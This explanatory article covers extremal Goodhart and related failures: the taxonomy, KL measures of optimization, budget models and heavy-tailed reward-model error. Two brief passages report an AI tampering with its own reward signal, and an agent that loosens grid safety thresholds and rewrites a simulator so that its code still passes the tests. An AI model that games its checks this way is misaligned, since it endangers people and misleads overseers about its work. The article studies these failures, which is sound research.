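# Extremal Goodhart: why a measure can stop tracking its goal at extreme values

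## Measures, goals and the effect of optimizing hard

Extremal Goodhart is a failure that can occur when people optimize a measure because their actual goal is hard to observe. In every case they have looked at, high values of the measure went with high values of the goal, but when they push the measure far above those values, the goal does not rise with it. The name comes from Goodhart's law, an adage from economics about statistical patterns that break once policymakers rely on them. Extremal Goodhart is one of four kinds of failure that researchers now group under that law.

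Scott Garrabrant's essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses the example of a basketball scout who knows nothing about people except their height. Height is the measure, M, which the scout observes and optimizes. Other writers call the measure a proxy or metric. Basketball ability is what the scout wants, so it is the goal, G. When both are on the same scale, the error is M − G, so a positive error means that height overrates the player. The ordinary range is the set of heights and situations in which people observed that taller players tend to be better. Optimization pressure is how strongly the scout favours height. Picking the tallest of a million applicants applies much more of it than picking the tallest of ten.

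### Goodhart's remark of 1975

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He presented this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists his paper as the first to refer to Goodhart's law. The version most people know, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

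The regularity he had in mind concerned how much money people and companies hold. Economists at the Bank had estimated equations that predicted this from incomes, prices and interest rates. In 1971 the British authorities changed their approach to monetary policy. They dropped their ceilings on bank lending, and the big clearing banks gave up their agreements on interest rates. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management*, the 1984 reprint of the same paper, deals with the troubled years that followed. In 1974 Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, checked how the old equations had fared. He estimated them on data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. For broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, the equation forecast too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of those it missed by more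 than twice its standard error. The equation for narrow money did better, with only two misses of that size.

Hacche considered three explanations: the equations had the wrong form, the estimates of their coefficients were poor, or the structure of the economy had changed. He thought all three might contribute but put most weight on the third. After the reform, banks began to compete for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit in their own names, which made interest-bearing money more attractive to hold.

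Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns real correlations, not spurious ones, and that these depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Sales of wedding rings may well predict births a year or so later, but a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, since couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

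In Goodhart's case, banks and depositors responded to a change in policy, and none of this required extreme values. The modern categories therefore extend his remark, and the researchers who drew them up say that the categories do not match what he originally discussed.

### Selection, and how to measure its strength

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from a simple model. A system can be in any of a set of states s. Each state has a goal value G(s) and a measure value M(s), and a decision-maker, called the regulator, can act only on M(s). The regulator chooses a threshold c and keeps only the states for which M(s) ≥ c. Raising c increases the optimization pressure. What matters is how the average of G among the remaining states changes as c rises.

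Best-of-n sampling does much the same with a random sample. It draws n candidates from a starting distribution, scores each with the measure and keeps the highest scorer. With a language model, the candidates are n answers to the same prompt. There is no optimization pressure at n = 1, and the pressure increases with n.

To put a threshold and a best-of-n on one scale, researchers use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a number for how far an optimized distribution q has moved from its starting distribution p:

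KL(q‖p) = average over y drawn from q of log( q(y) / p(y) )

Optimization changes the probability of each outcome by some ratio. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of that ratio, averaged over outcomes drawn from the optimized distribution, and its unit is the nat. If optimization keeps only the states that pass a threshold, and a fraction f of the starting distribution passes, each surviving state becomes 1/f times as likely as before, so the divergence is log(1/f). When one state in a thousand passes, the divergence is about 6.9 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the threshold case to explain the idea.

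For best-of-n, replace each candidate's score with its rank u, the share of the starting distribution that scores lower. A single draw has a rank spread evenly between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below a given u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then the winner's average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is log n plus (n − 1) times the winner's average of log u. That last average works out at −1/n, and so

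KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this comes to 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000 it is 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used both sizes, fitting curves on samples of up to 1,000 and then testing them at 60,000. Best-of-1,000 is about one nat below the one-in-a-thousand threshold because it is a looser filter. In roughly 37% of attempts, none of the thousand draws lands in the top thousandth. Because of the logarithm, sixty times as many candidates adds only about four nats, so OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

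The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a fair coin for which heads scores higher. Best-of-n returns heads almost every time once n is moderately large. The true divergence can't exceed log 2 (about 0.69 nats), which is its value when heads is certain, but the formula keeps growing with n. The derivation above fails for the coin because it assumes that no two draws tie. The formula is accurate when every output is very improbable. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.002 nats for n = 1,000 and δ of one in a billion. A model that writes long answers will usually be close to this case, but one that answers yes or no will not.

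A nat of KL also doesn't represent the same amount of pressure under every method. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model step by step towards outputs that score well. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in scores. A model can also drift in ways unrelated to the measure, which adds KL but no pressure, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. They concluded that KL is a useful measure of pressure within one method but should not be used to compare two.

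### Selecting high scores and raising them

Thresholds and best-of-n select states that already score high, without changing them. An intervention instead changes a state to raise its score, and this can change the relationship that made the score informative.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Choosing a site doesn't affect the wind, but building many windmills there can change wind speeds enough to invalidate the relationship the planner relied on. This can happen even if the original model was correct and the planner understood the relationship perfectly.

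Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a test for whether intervention caused the problem. It did if the problem goes away when one only samples states with a high measure instead of acting to make the measure high. Someone who chooses between algorithms by their scores on test inputs avoids this kind of problem, because the choice doesn't affect how well an algorithm performs. Best-of-n also avoids it, because picking an answer changes neither its text nor its quality.

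### Four kinds of failure

The scout's problem can go wrong in each of the four ways that Garrabrant distinguished.

- Regressional Goodhart: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for lucky noise. A random seven-footer in their twenties is probably a worse player than the best player, who on Garrabrant's account is only 6′3″.
- Extremal Goodhart: states with an extreme measure may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed the link. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
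- Causal Goodhart: the measure and the goal go together, but raising the measure does not raise the goal. Garrabrant's example swaps the roles, with a person who wants to be taller, notices that tall people play basketball well, and takes up practice.
- Adversarial Goodhart: other people with goals of their own learn which measure counts and exploit it. Aspiring players lie about their height.

Several of these often occur at once, and not everyone accepts the list. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind is hardly Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average all the way up, height is an imperfect measure, but it is no worse among the tallest players than it was before anyone selected on it. The same critic finds the adversarial category too broad. Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already described that category as less clear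 than the others and in need of more work. Usage also varies. Gao and colleagues apply "causal" to a case that involves only selection. In their case, longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are both long and good, so choosing for length need not improve quality. This would not count as causal by Garrabrant's test.

A regime is a set of conditions under which one relation links measure and goal. In a causal regime change, the process behind that link is different at extreme values, so the old relation misleads even someone who learned it correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as extremal rather than causal Goodhart, despite its name, because selection can move a system into such a region without any intervention. They also count as extremal the cases where a single relation holds everywhere but someone approximated it too simply.

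### Reward models and the tails of the error

Much of the experimental work on these failures uses language models, usually with a reward model as the measure. Developers would like to optimize for qualities such as helpfulness or factual accuracy, but checking either one takes careful human work. So they collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, train a model to predict those judgements, and use its score as the measure. Because the goal itself is still hard to observe, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. It supplies the training labels for smaller reward models and provides a value of G for any answer, so experimenters can compute the error M − G. This setup leaves out any difference between what human judges prefer and what people actually want, which is a further source of error outside the laboratory.

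The shape of that error's distribution matters as well as its typical size. Very large values become rare very fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but stay far more common in a heavy-tailed one. IEEE's *Heavily-tailed distribution* defines a heavy-tailed distribution as one whose tail decays more slowly than any exponential. For example, a light-tailed quantity whose chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ passes 10 about once in 22,000 draws and 20 about once in 485 million. A heavy-tailed quantity whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x² passes 10 once in 100 draws and 20 once in 400. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, notes that most normal samples lie close to the mean, while heavy-tailed samples frequently differ from one another by orders of magnitude.

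If a reward model's error had a heavy upper tail, a few answers would score far above their true worth. Developers often try to contain such errors with a KL penalty, which reduces the optimized model's reward as it moves away from its starting distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty's guarantees depend on whether the error is light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

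## The view that extreme values bring different conditions

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant begins his explanation of extremal Goodhart with the remark that "Patterns tend to break at simple joints." Most regularities have exceptions, and the exceptions often share a simple description. "M is very large" is a very simple description, so he treats very high scores as a likely place for a pattern to stop holding. Data from the ordinary range do little to rule this out. Very high values of M are rare, so even if they all occurred with low values of G, the correlation across the whole population would hardly change.

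On this view, the scout's statistics about height were correct, but the scout was wrong to rely on them for people unlike those measured.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare extremal Goodhart to extrapolation in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. Extrapolation estimates a value beyond the points already observed, while interpolation estimates one between them. Regressional Goodhart is more like interpolation, because the noise is present throughout the ordinary range and an analyst can measure it and discount high scores accordingly. Demski and Garrabrant find extremal Goodhart "especially scary" because the change can be sharp and come "with little or no warning". The measure may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization.

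They also give a rough order in which the four kinds of failure appear as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Someone whose measure works well after correcting for noise may not have optimized hard enough to encounter extremal failure.

An optimizer could allow for surprises by assigning some probability to bad outcomes at extreme values and maximizing the expected goal instead of the raw measure. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this works in principle if the probabilities reflect the real risks well enough. They worry that the optimizer then searches for whatever looks best according to those probabilities. If the probabilities leave out some kind of disaster, options that lead to it carry no penalty, and a hard search will pick one whenever it otherwise scores well. They also doubt that a person's judgement would stay reliable under such a search,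 so a machine that copied human judgements of value perfectly would still have the problem.

A short calculation shows how much this view has to assume. Suppose that the error M − G is never larger than ε, in either direction, in any state at all. Let m be the state with the highest measure and g the state with the highest goal. Then

G(m) ≥ M(m) − ε ≥ M(g) − ε ≥ G(g) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because m has the highest measure. Maximizing M therefore loses at most 2ε of the goal, however strong the optimization. Serious harm requires states where the error is large and enough optimization to reach them. A large error doesn't by itself establish a change of regime, since it could also be a rare fluke of measurement. The different-conditions view adds a reason to expect large errors where M is highest.

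### One relation or two

Manheim and Garrabrant call it model insufficiency when one relationship holds at all values but someone approximated it too simply, either because they had too few observations or because they preferred a simple measure. Their example from machine learning is a curve fitted with a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms were small in the data. Those terms grow fastest, so they matter most at the extreme values that selection favours.

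Suppose G = M − M³/1000 and all the data lie between M = 0 and M = 5. The cubic term is at most 0.125 in that range, so an analyst with slightly noisy data would probably settle on G = M. At M = 10 the term is 1, which is still a tolerable error. Under the same relation, G peaks at about 12.2 near M = 18 and then falls, passing zero near M = 32.

For a change of regime, where a different relation holds beyond some point a, Manheim and Garrabrant give a two-part formula:

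- G = M + x, where M ≤ a
- G = M + y, where M > a

If a = 5, x = 0 and y = −10, the measure matches the goal exactly up to M = 5, where the goal is also 5. At M = 6 the goal drops to −4. It then rises by one for every unit of M and returns to 5 at M = 15. Anyone who can push M to 20 gets a goal of 10, twice the best value in the ordinary range.

So if x and y are constants, crossing the boundary lowers G once but doesn't change its slope. That drop matters a great deal to someone who can only reach M = 12, where G is 2, and not at all to someone who can reach 30. For more pressure to keep making things worse, a different function has to hold above a. One example is G = 10 − M, which fits the formula if y can vary with M, as y = 10 − 2M. Both functions give 5 at M = 5, so G doesn't jump there. Above that point, each unit of M lowers G by one and increases the error by two.

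| M | One relation: G = M − M³/1000 | Shift above 5: G = M − 10 | Reversal above 5: G = 10 − M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.97 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4.88 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5.78 | −4 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 11.63 | 5 | −5 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 |
| 30 | 3 | 20 | −20 |

The shift is the most abrupt of the three but does the least harm in the long run. The reversal causes no sudden change at the boundary, but the goal never recovers. Demski and Garrabrant therefore conflate how suddenly the harm begins with whether it lasts when they describe a sharp change.

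Model insufficiency and regime change are harder to separate than the formulas make it seem. Any two-part function can be written as one function with a kink in it, and some critics count every such failure as a modelling error for roughly that reason. Still, the forms differ in what the ordinary range contains. In the first column, the function already bends below 5, deviating by up to 0.125, which very precise data might detect. In the other two columns, the values up to 5 are identical, and they would be the same if no change followed.

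### Four ways the relation can change

The formula leaves open why a different relation should hold above a. The examples in this literature suggest at least four reasons.

**The instrument fails.** Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind is stronger than they can tolerate. Up to that limit, engineers can predict wind damage from the reading. Suppose a gauge reads 45 metres per second when the true speed is 60. Wind pressure rises with the square of speed, so a building at that site takes about 78% more pressure than an engineer would calculate from the reading. The physics of the wind hasn't changed, only the relationship between wind speed and reading. An engineer who ranks sites by their readings will make the largest errors at the windiest ones.

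A related case is an AI system tampering with its own reward signal. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this may be extremal Goodhart, because typical actions leave the signal alone while the highest-scoring actions tend to manipulate it. They are not sure, because it could also be causal Goodhart, since tampering is an intervention, or a fifth kind.

**The physical process differs.** Manheim and Garrabrant's other wind example uses height as the measure and wind speed as the goal. Near the ground, friction slows the air, and wind speed generally increases with height. Above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the atmosphere that the surface directly affects, the relation is different. A surveyor whose instruments all work could learn the relation near the ground perfectly from masts and towers and still be wrong about the air above.

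**Extreme values can have a different cause.** Most tall people are tall for ordinary reasons that leave the rest of the body working well. Above some height, a disorder becomes the likelier explanation. Robert Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and according to *Goodhart Taxonomy* he had little feeling in his legs and feet.

Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose men's heights are normally distributed, with a mean of 70 inches and a standard deviation of 3, and that one man in 100,000 has a growth disorder. Heights in this group are also normally distributed, with a mean of 80 inches and a standard deviation of 6. About one in 770 men of 6′8″ then has the disorder. At 7′0″, 18% have it, and at 7′6″, all but about one in 5,600 do. Asking for ten more inches can therefore take the scout from a population in which the disorder is negligible to one in which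 almost everybody has it.

This route doesn't fit the definition of a regime change as neatly as the wind examples do. One fixed joint distribution of height, health and ability covers the whole population, but the mix of causes behind a given height changes with height. Wadlow's case can therefore be described as a different process at work in one individual, or as part of the unusual tail of a single population distribution. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so Wadlow is weak evidence for choosing this view over a purely statistical one.

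**A neglected need starts to limit health.** In Garrabrant's example, humans evolved to like sugar because it was correlated with nutrition and survival in an environment with little sugar. People then became good at getting sugar, ate far too much and grew less healthy. More sugar helps almost regardless of the rest of the diet when energy is scarce, but once energy is plentiful, health depends on other needs, which sugar either doesn't help meet or makes harder to meet.

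### A model with a shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this last route mathematically. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the goal G rises with every one of them. The designer can include only some of the attributes in the measure M, which rises with each attribute it includes. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute has a minimum value. An optimizer, called the robot, moves through feasible states until M is as high as it can get.

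Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. If some unmentioned attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would leave M unchanged and free some of the budget. Spending that on a mentioned attribute would raise M, so the state could not have been the maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The goal, G, is their sum. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer's measure covers only revenue and engagement. In their plot of the result, the goal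 rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens for every other pair of attributes the measure could have covered.

Some definite numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Let revenue and engagement both start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 5, with every floor at zero. M is then 2 and G is 12, and the squares add up to 52, so nearly half the budget is free. An optimizer that takes nothing it doesn't need can raise revenue and engagement to 5 each without touching the other two. Throughout this stretch G = M + 10. At M = 10 the budget runs out, with G at 20, the highest value any feasible state allows. From here on every gain in M comes out of diversity and well-being, and the relation becomes

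G = M + √(200 − M²)

When M = 14, the goal G has fallen to 16. The optimizer stops at M ≈ 14.1, where the two unmentioned attributes are zero and G ≈ 14.1.

This is a regime change in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, with a = 10, caused by the budget starting to bind. The slope of G against M is exactly 1 up to the boundary, drops to 0 there and reaches −6 at M = 14. If the budget binds from the start, the same model and measure give model insufficiency instead. For example, if diversity and well-being begin at 7 instead of 5, the squares already add up to 100, so the second formula holds from the beginning. G then rises from 16 to 20 and falls to 14.1 along one smooth curve, whose slope is already a little below 1 at the start. Which form neglecting a need produces therefore depends on whether the budget begins with slack.

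Both versions are extremal rather than causal by Garrabrant's test. Someone who only sampled feasible states and kept the one with the highest M would get the same result, because everything else is at its minimum in the states with the highest M.

G rises and then falls because of changes in what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, which is how much G gains from an attribute per unit of budget spent on it. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). In the version with no slack, budget spent on revenue at level 1 adds seven times as much to G as the same budget spent on diversity at level 7, so moving resources to revenue raises G. Later, revenue becomes the less sensitive attribute, but M gives no reason to stop moving resources to it. Either diminishing returns in the goal or rising costs can produce this pattern.

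Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, for any level u of the goal, the set of states that the cost function allows and that score at least u must be compact. Here, this means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that the cost function rules out or that scores below u. Second, at least one attribute that the measure leaves out must have a low enough minimum. They prove that, if the first condition holds, such a minimum exists for any measure that leaves out an attribute.

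*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) proposes two remedies. The optimizer can hold constant the attributes that the measure leaves out, or the designer can keep revising the measure to cover whichever attributes are most sensitive at the moment. Referees for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, had doubts about both. In a review published with the paper, one pointed out that an optimizer told to keep a tree at constant height would have to keep cutting it. The referee added that working out which attributes are most sensitive requires knowing the true goal, and that a designer who knew the goal could use it as the measure.

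### Whether every gain has a cost

Another NeurIPS referee wrote that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work". The assumption about cost is the easiest to challenge. It seems to rule out changes that make things better all round, such as a more efficient design or an agreement that spares two countries a war. If every good thing has to come at the expense of another, we should expect the things a measure leaves out to be sacrificed.

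Put that way, the objection goes too far, because the model does allow every attribute to improve at once while part of the budget is free, as in the first stretch of the recommendation example. But replying that any real improvement uses some time or energy doesn't fully answer the objection, because the model still excludes attributes whose improvement frees at least as much budget as it uses. Sleep can be such an attribute. Tired people produce less, so even for an employer who measures only output, cutting the staff's sleep to the minimum would use up budget instead of freeing it. The second step of the proof then fails, and the theorem no longer applies to sleep.

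This narrows the result but doesn't overturn it. The employer will protect sleep only until more of it stops helping output, and the staff may well want more than that. The employer has no such reason to protect attributes that don't contribute to the measure, such as the pleasantness of the office for people who work equally hard anywhere. The model applies best when the budget is tight and the neglected attributes don't help raise M.

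In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth keeps the assumption that cost rises with every attribute, on the grounds that resources are finite. His version of the first theorem depends on this assumption, so he doesn't answer the objection about self-financing attributes. However, he drops the assumption that G rises with every attribute included in M; his proof requires only that M does. This extends the theorem to a designer who cares only about x and uses y because the two have gone together in the past. Optimizing M then drives x to its floor, which explains why the correlation disappears under pressure.

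Neth's own criticism concerns compactness, which he finds both too weak and too strong. In his example, the goal is the sum of two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, but the measure is x alone. Each attribute has a floor of zero, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing x leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. The goal falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3) but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2), even though the compactness condition holds in both cases. The floor on beauty limits the damage. The recommendation system with slack is another case where the goal rises, from 12 to 14.1.

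The condition is too strong because no goal with a lower limit can satisfy it. With such a goal, every feasible state scores at least u when u is low enough, so the set of states scoring at least u is unbounded. Yet a measure can still mislead in this case. Neth rescales the goal x + y to lie between 0 and 1, keeping the order of all the states, and maximizing x still leads to the same corner.

He proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest possible G keeps some unmentioned attribute above its floor. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximizing M does not maximize G. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximizing M must then eventually leave the world worse off than it started.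 The world at (3, 3) meets both conditions, and the one at (2, 2) meets only the first.

These conditions are easier to interpret than compactness, but Actual Balance assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute. The theorem shows that neglected attributes fall to their lowest values, and Actual Balance then simply assumes that this would be worse than the present. Whether that assumption holds has to be investigated in each case. Neth thinks it plausible when the neglected attributes matter a lot, but he also gives an example where neglect does no harm. If the goal is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and the measure is y, then a unit of y adds twice as much to the goal as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the budget, so the goal and the measure are highest in the same state. His results, like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, concern where optimization ends up and leave open how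 soon the trouble starts.

### A result without a budget

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion using a model without a shared budget. In it, a designer fixes the measure in advance. A highly capable agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected measure. Both the measure and the goal depend only on the outcome.

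Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing, such as a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which would fall over and lie there, useless but doing little harm. The second is a highly capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary objective and might rearrange the world to raise a score unrelated to anything people want. They consider settings where the second baseline is far worse than the first, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two.

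Their main theorem sets a minimum for the information about G that M must carry if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(V ‖ w)

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The value w is the average true reward under the best arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. The KL term compares two yes-or-no distributions, one with probability V of "yes" and the other with probability w. If V = 0.5, w = 0.01 and p is one in a million, the KL term is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is about 2.3 million bits.

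That is only about 0.3 megabytes, a manageable amount for any designer. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be vastly larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they think describing a single acceptable outcome could take terabytes, and the designer would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones proved unattainable. The KL term would grow that large only if acceptable outcomes were extraordinarily rare among the possible ones. The requirement derived from the theorem depends on estimates of this kind, which the theorem doesn't provide.

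It also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so what the designer conveys about one outcome doesn't help with any other. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes with the same value into clusters, but one cluster still carries no information about another. This is an extreme form of the different-conditions view, in which every cluster is its own regime. Real outcomes are surely more alike than that, and Marklund and colleagues leave weaker kinds of generalization to future work. Their result is therefore more useful as an account of what would happen in a world full of unrelated regimes than as evidence that the world is like that.

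Their most concrete example is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The agent is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages fall while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to make either change, since even getting a code change accepted takes skill. By Garrabrant's test, though, much of this failure is causal. Someone who only looked for existing grids with few outages would mostly find well-run ones. The failure arises when the agent lowers the count by changing the safeguards that produce it.

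## The view that rare large errors explain the failure

A measure can stop tracking its goal at high scores even if the same joint distribution of goal and error covers every case. A large positive error is one way to reach a high score, so selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors. The resulting gap between measure and goal among the top scorers is called statistical tail divergence. On this view, the goal's value among the top scorers depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions.

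### Normal errors

Regressional Goodhart, where the measure M is the goal G plus noise, is the mildest case. Manheim and Garrabrant assume the noise is normally distributed, in which case G is predictably smaller than M among very high scores.

Let G and the error be independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The two are then interchangeable, and each accounts for half of any given score on average. If the variances differ, the goal's share of the score is its share of the total variance:

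average G at a given M = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

With equal variances, the average goal value at a given M is M/2. Only about one case in 91,000 scores 6 or more. At M = 6 the goal is 3 on average, give or take about 0.7, and at M = 8 it is 4. The average goal value rises more slowly than the measure but never falls, so the top scorer is still the best choice.

An analyst who knows both M and G for 10,000 random cases can estimate the slope to within about 0.01. That gives a prediction for M = 6 that is accurate to within about 0.06, even though the data probably contain no score that high. The prediction assumes that the same line continues that far, which proponents of the different-conditions view doubt.

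The correlation between measure and goal weakens under selection because the selected scores lie close together, while their errors vary almost as much as before. It falls from 0.71 across the whole population to 0.25 among the top thousandth of scores and 0.18 among the top millionth. But the average goal value still rises from 2.4 in the top thousandth to 3.5 in the top millionth, so a falling correlation doesn't show that selection has stopped working.

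### One large error in a thousand

Suppose G is still standard normal, but the error is 0 except in one case in 1,000, where it is 10. These large errors occur independently of G. The overall correlation between M and G is 0.95, so by the usual standard this measure is much better than the one with normal errors.

| Keep cases with M above | Share of cases kept | Share of those with the error | Average G |
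|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 42 | 4% | 2.27 |
| 2.4 | 1 in 109 | 11% | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 in 426 | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1 in 969 | 97% | 0.13 |
| 8 | 1 in 1,023 | nearly all | 0.06 |
| 12 | 1 in 44,000 | nearly all | 2.37 |
| 13 | 1 in 741,000 | nearly all | 3.28 |

As the threshold rises, the goal value of the selected cases rises and then collapses, without any change of regime. Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 removes nearly all the accurate scores but hardly any of the errors, because a case with an error of 10 passes unless its goal value is extremely low. The remaining cases are therefore an almost random sample of the population. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 draws has the same problem, because at least one draw contains the error in 63% of attempts.

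Once the threshold on M passes 10, the average goal value among the selected cases starts to rise again. A case can only score above 13 if it has the error and also a goal value above 3, so selecting for higher scores again selects for higher goal values. A threshold of 13 gives better results than any lower one, but someone who stopped looking at M = 8 would conclude that strong optimization had ruined the measure.

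An analyst with 10,000 ordinary cases would expect to find about ten of these errors. They would be easy to spot because their scores would be around 10, while almost all the others would be below 4. If the error occurred once in a million cases, a sample of that size would have a 99% chance of containing none. The error would also do no harm until selection became far stricter.

### When selection achieves nothing

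In the essay that started much of this work, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023), the advice is that people shouldn't optimize too hard if the error is heavy-tailed but can go "full speed ahead" if it is light-tailed. Drake Thomas posted it on the forum LessWrong, and he and Thomas Kwa proved the underlying theorem together. It reappears in the 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues for NeurIPS. The theorem has four conditions:

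- The goal and the error are independent.
- The goal has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential. If someone adds two independent errors, the chance that the sum exceeds a large x approaches twice the chance that one error does. A huge sum therefore almost always comes from one huge error and not from two fairly large ones.
- The goal's tail is lighter than the error's by a clear margin. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(G > t) / P(error > t) goes to 0 as t grows.

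Under these conditions, as t grows, the average of G among cases with M ≥ t approaches the average of G in the whole population. Kwa and Thomas call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name is misleading, because the selected cases are on average no worse than random ones. When one reader objected to the name on these grounds, the reply was that it echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old task entirely when it learns a new one. Getting no improvement is still a serious failure for a developer who trains a model to be safer.

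Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x², and the threshold is 100. A case with G = 0 passes only if its error exceeds 100, which has a chance of one in 10,000. A case with G = 2 needs an error above 98, which has a chance of one in 9,604. The extra two units of G make a case only 4% more likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence about the goal. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 6, the same two units make a case about 32,000 times more likely to pass.

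The proof also has to rule out cases where the goal value is large. For the goal value and the error to both be moderately large, two unlikely events must happen at once. A goal value close to t could pass with almost no error, but the last condition makes such values far rarer than errors of the same size.

A matching result covers light-tailed errors. If P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) goes to 0, as it does for a normal error, the average goal grows without limit as the threshold rises. The goal must be independent of the error and have a finite mean and no upper bound, but its tail can be much lighter than the error's. An exponential error falls between the two results because this ratio stays constant. With a standard normal goal and an exponential error of mean 1, the average goal approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

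Both theorems concern unlimited selection. The error of 10 that occurs once in a thousand cases has a maximum, so it falls under the favourable case, and the goal eventually recovers as selection increases. Before then, the goal drops from 2.4 to almost zero. More optimization can therefore make the goal worse even when the error is light-tailed and independent.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

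Developers who use a KL penalty usually maximize the average measure minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the measure is heavy-tailed under the starting model, other models can combine an arbitrarily high average measure with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

The construction takes all outputs that score above some very high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t. Because these outputs score more than t, this adds at least about c to the average. The resulting KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × the log of the factor by which their probability has grown, and for a heavy tail this shrinks to 0 as t increases.

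Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x². Scores above a million occur once in a trillion outputs and average two million. Raising their probability to one in 10,000 adds 200 to the average score and leaves 99.99% of the model's answers unchanged, with a KL divergence of about 0.0017 nats. The chi-squared divergence for the same change would be about 10,000, because it depends on the square of the factor by which the probability grows.

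If the goal is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in its average. For a normally distributed goal, the limit is √(2 × KL) standard deviations, or about 0.06 in this example. None of this requires the error to be independent of the goal.

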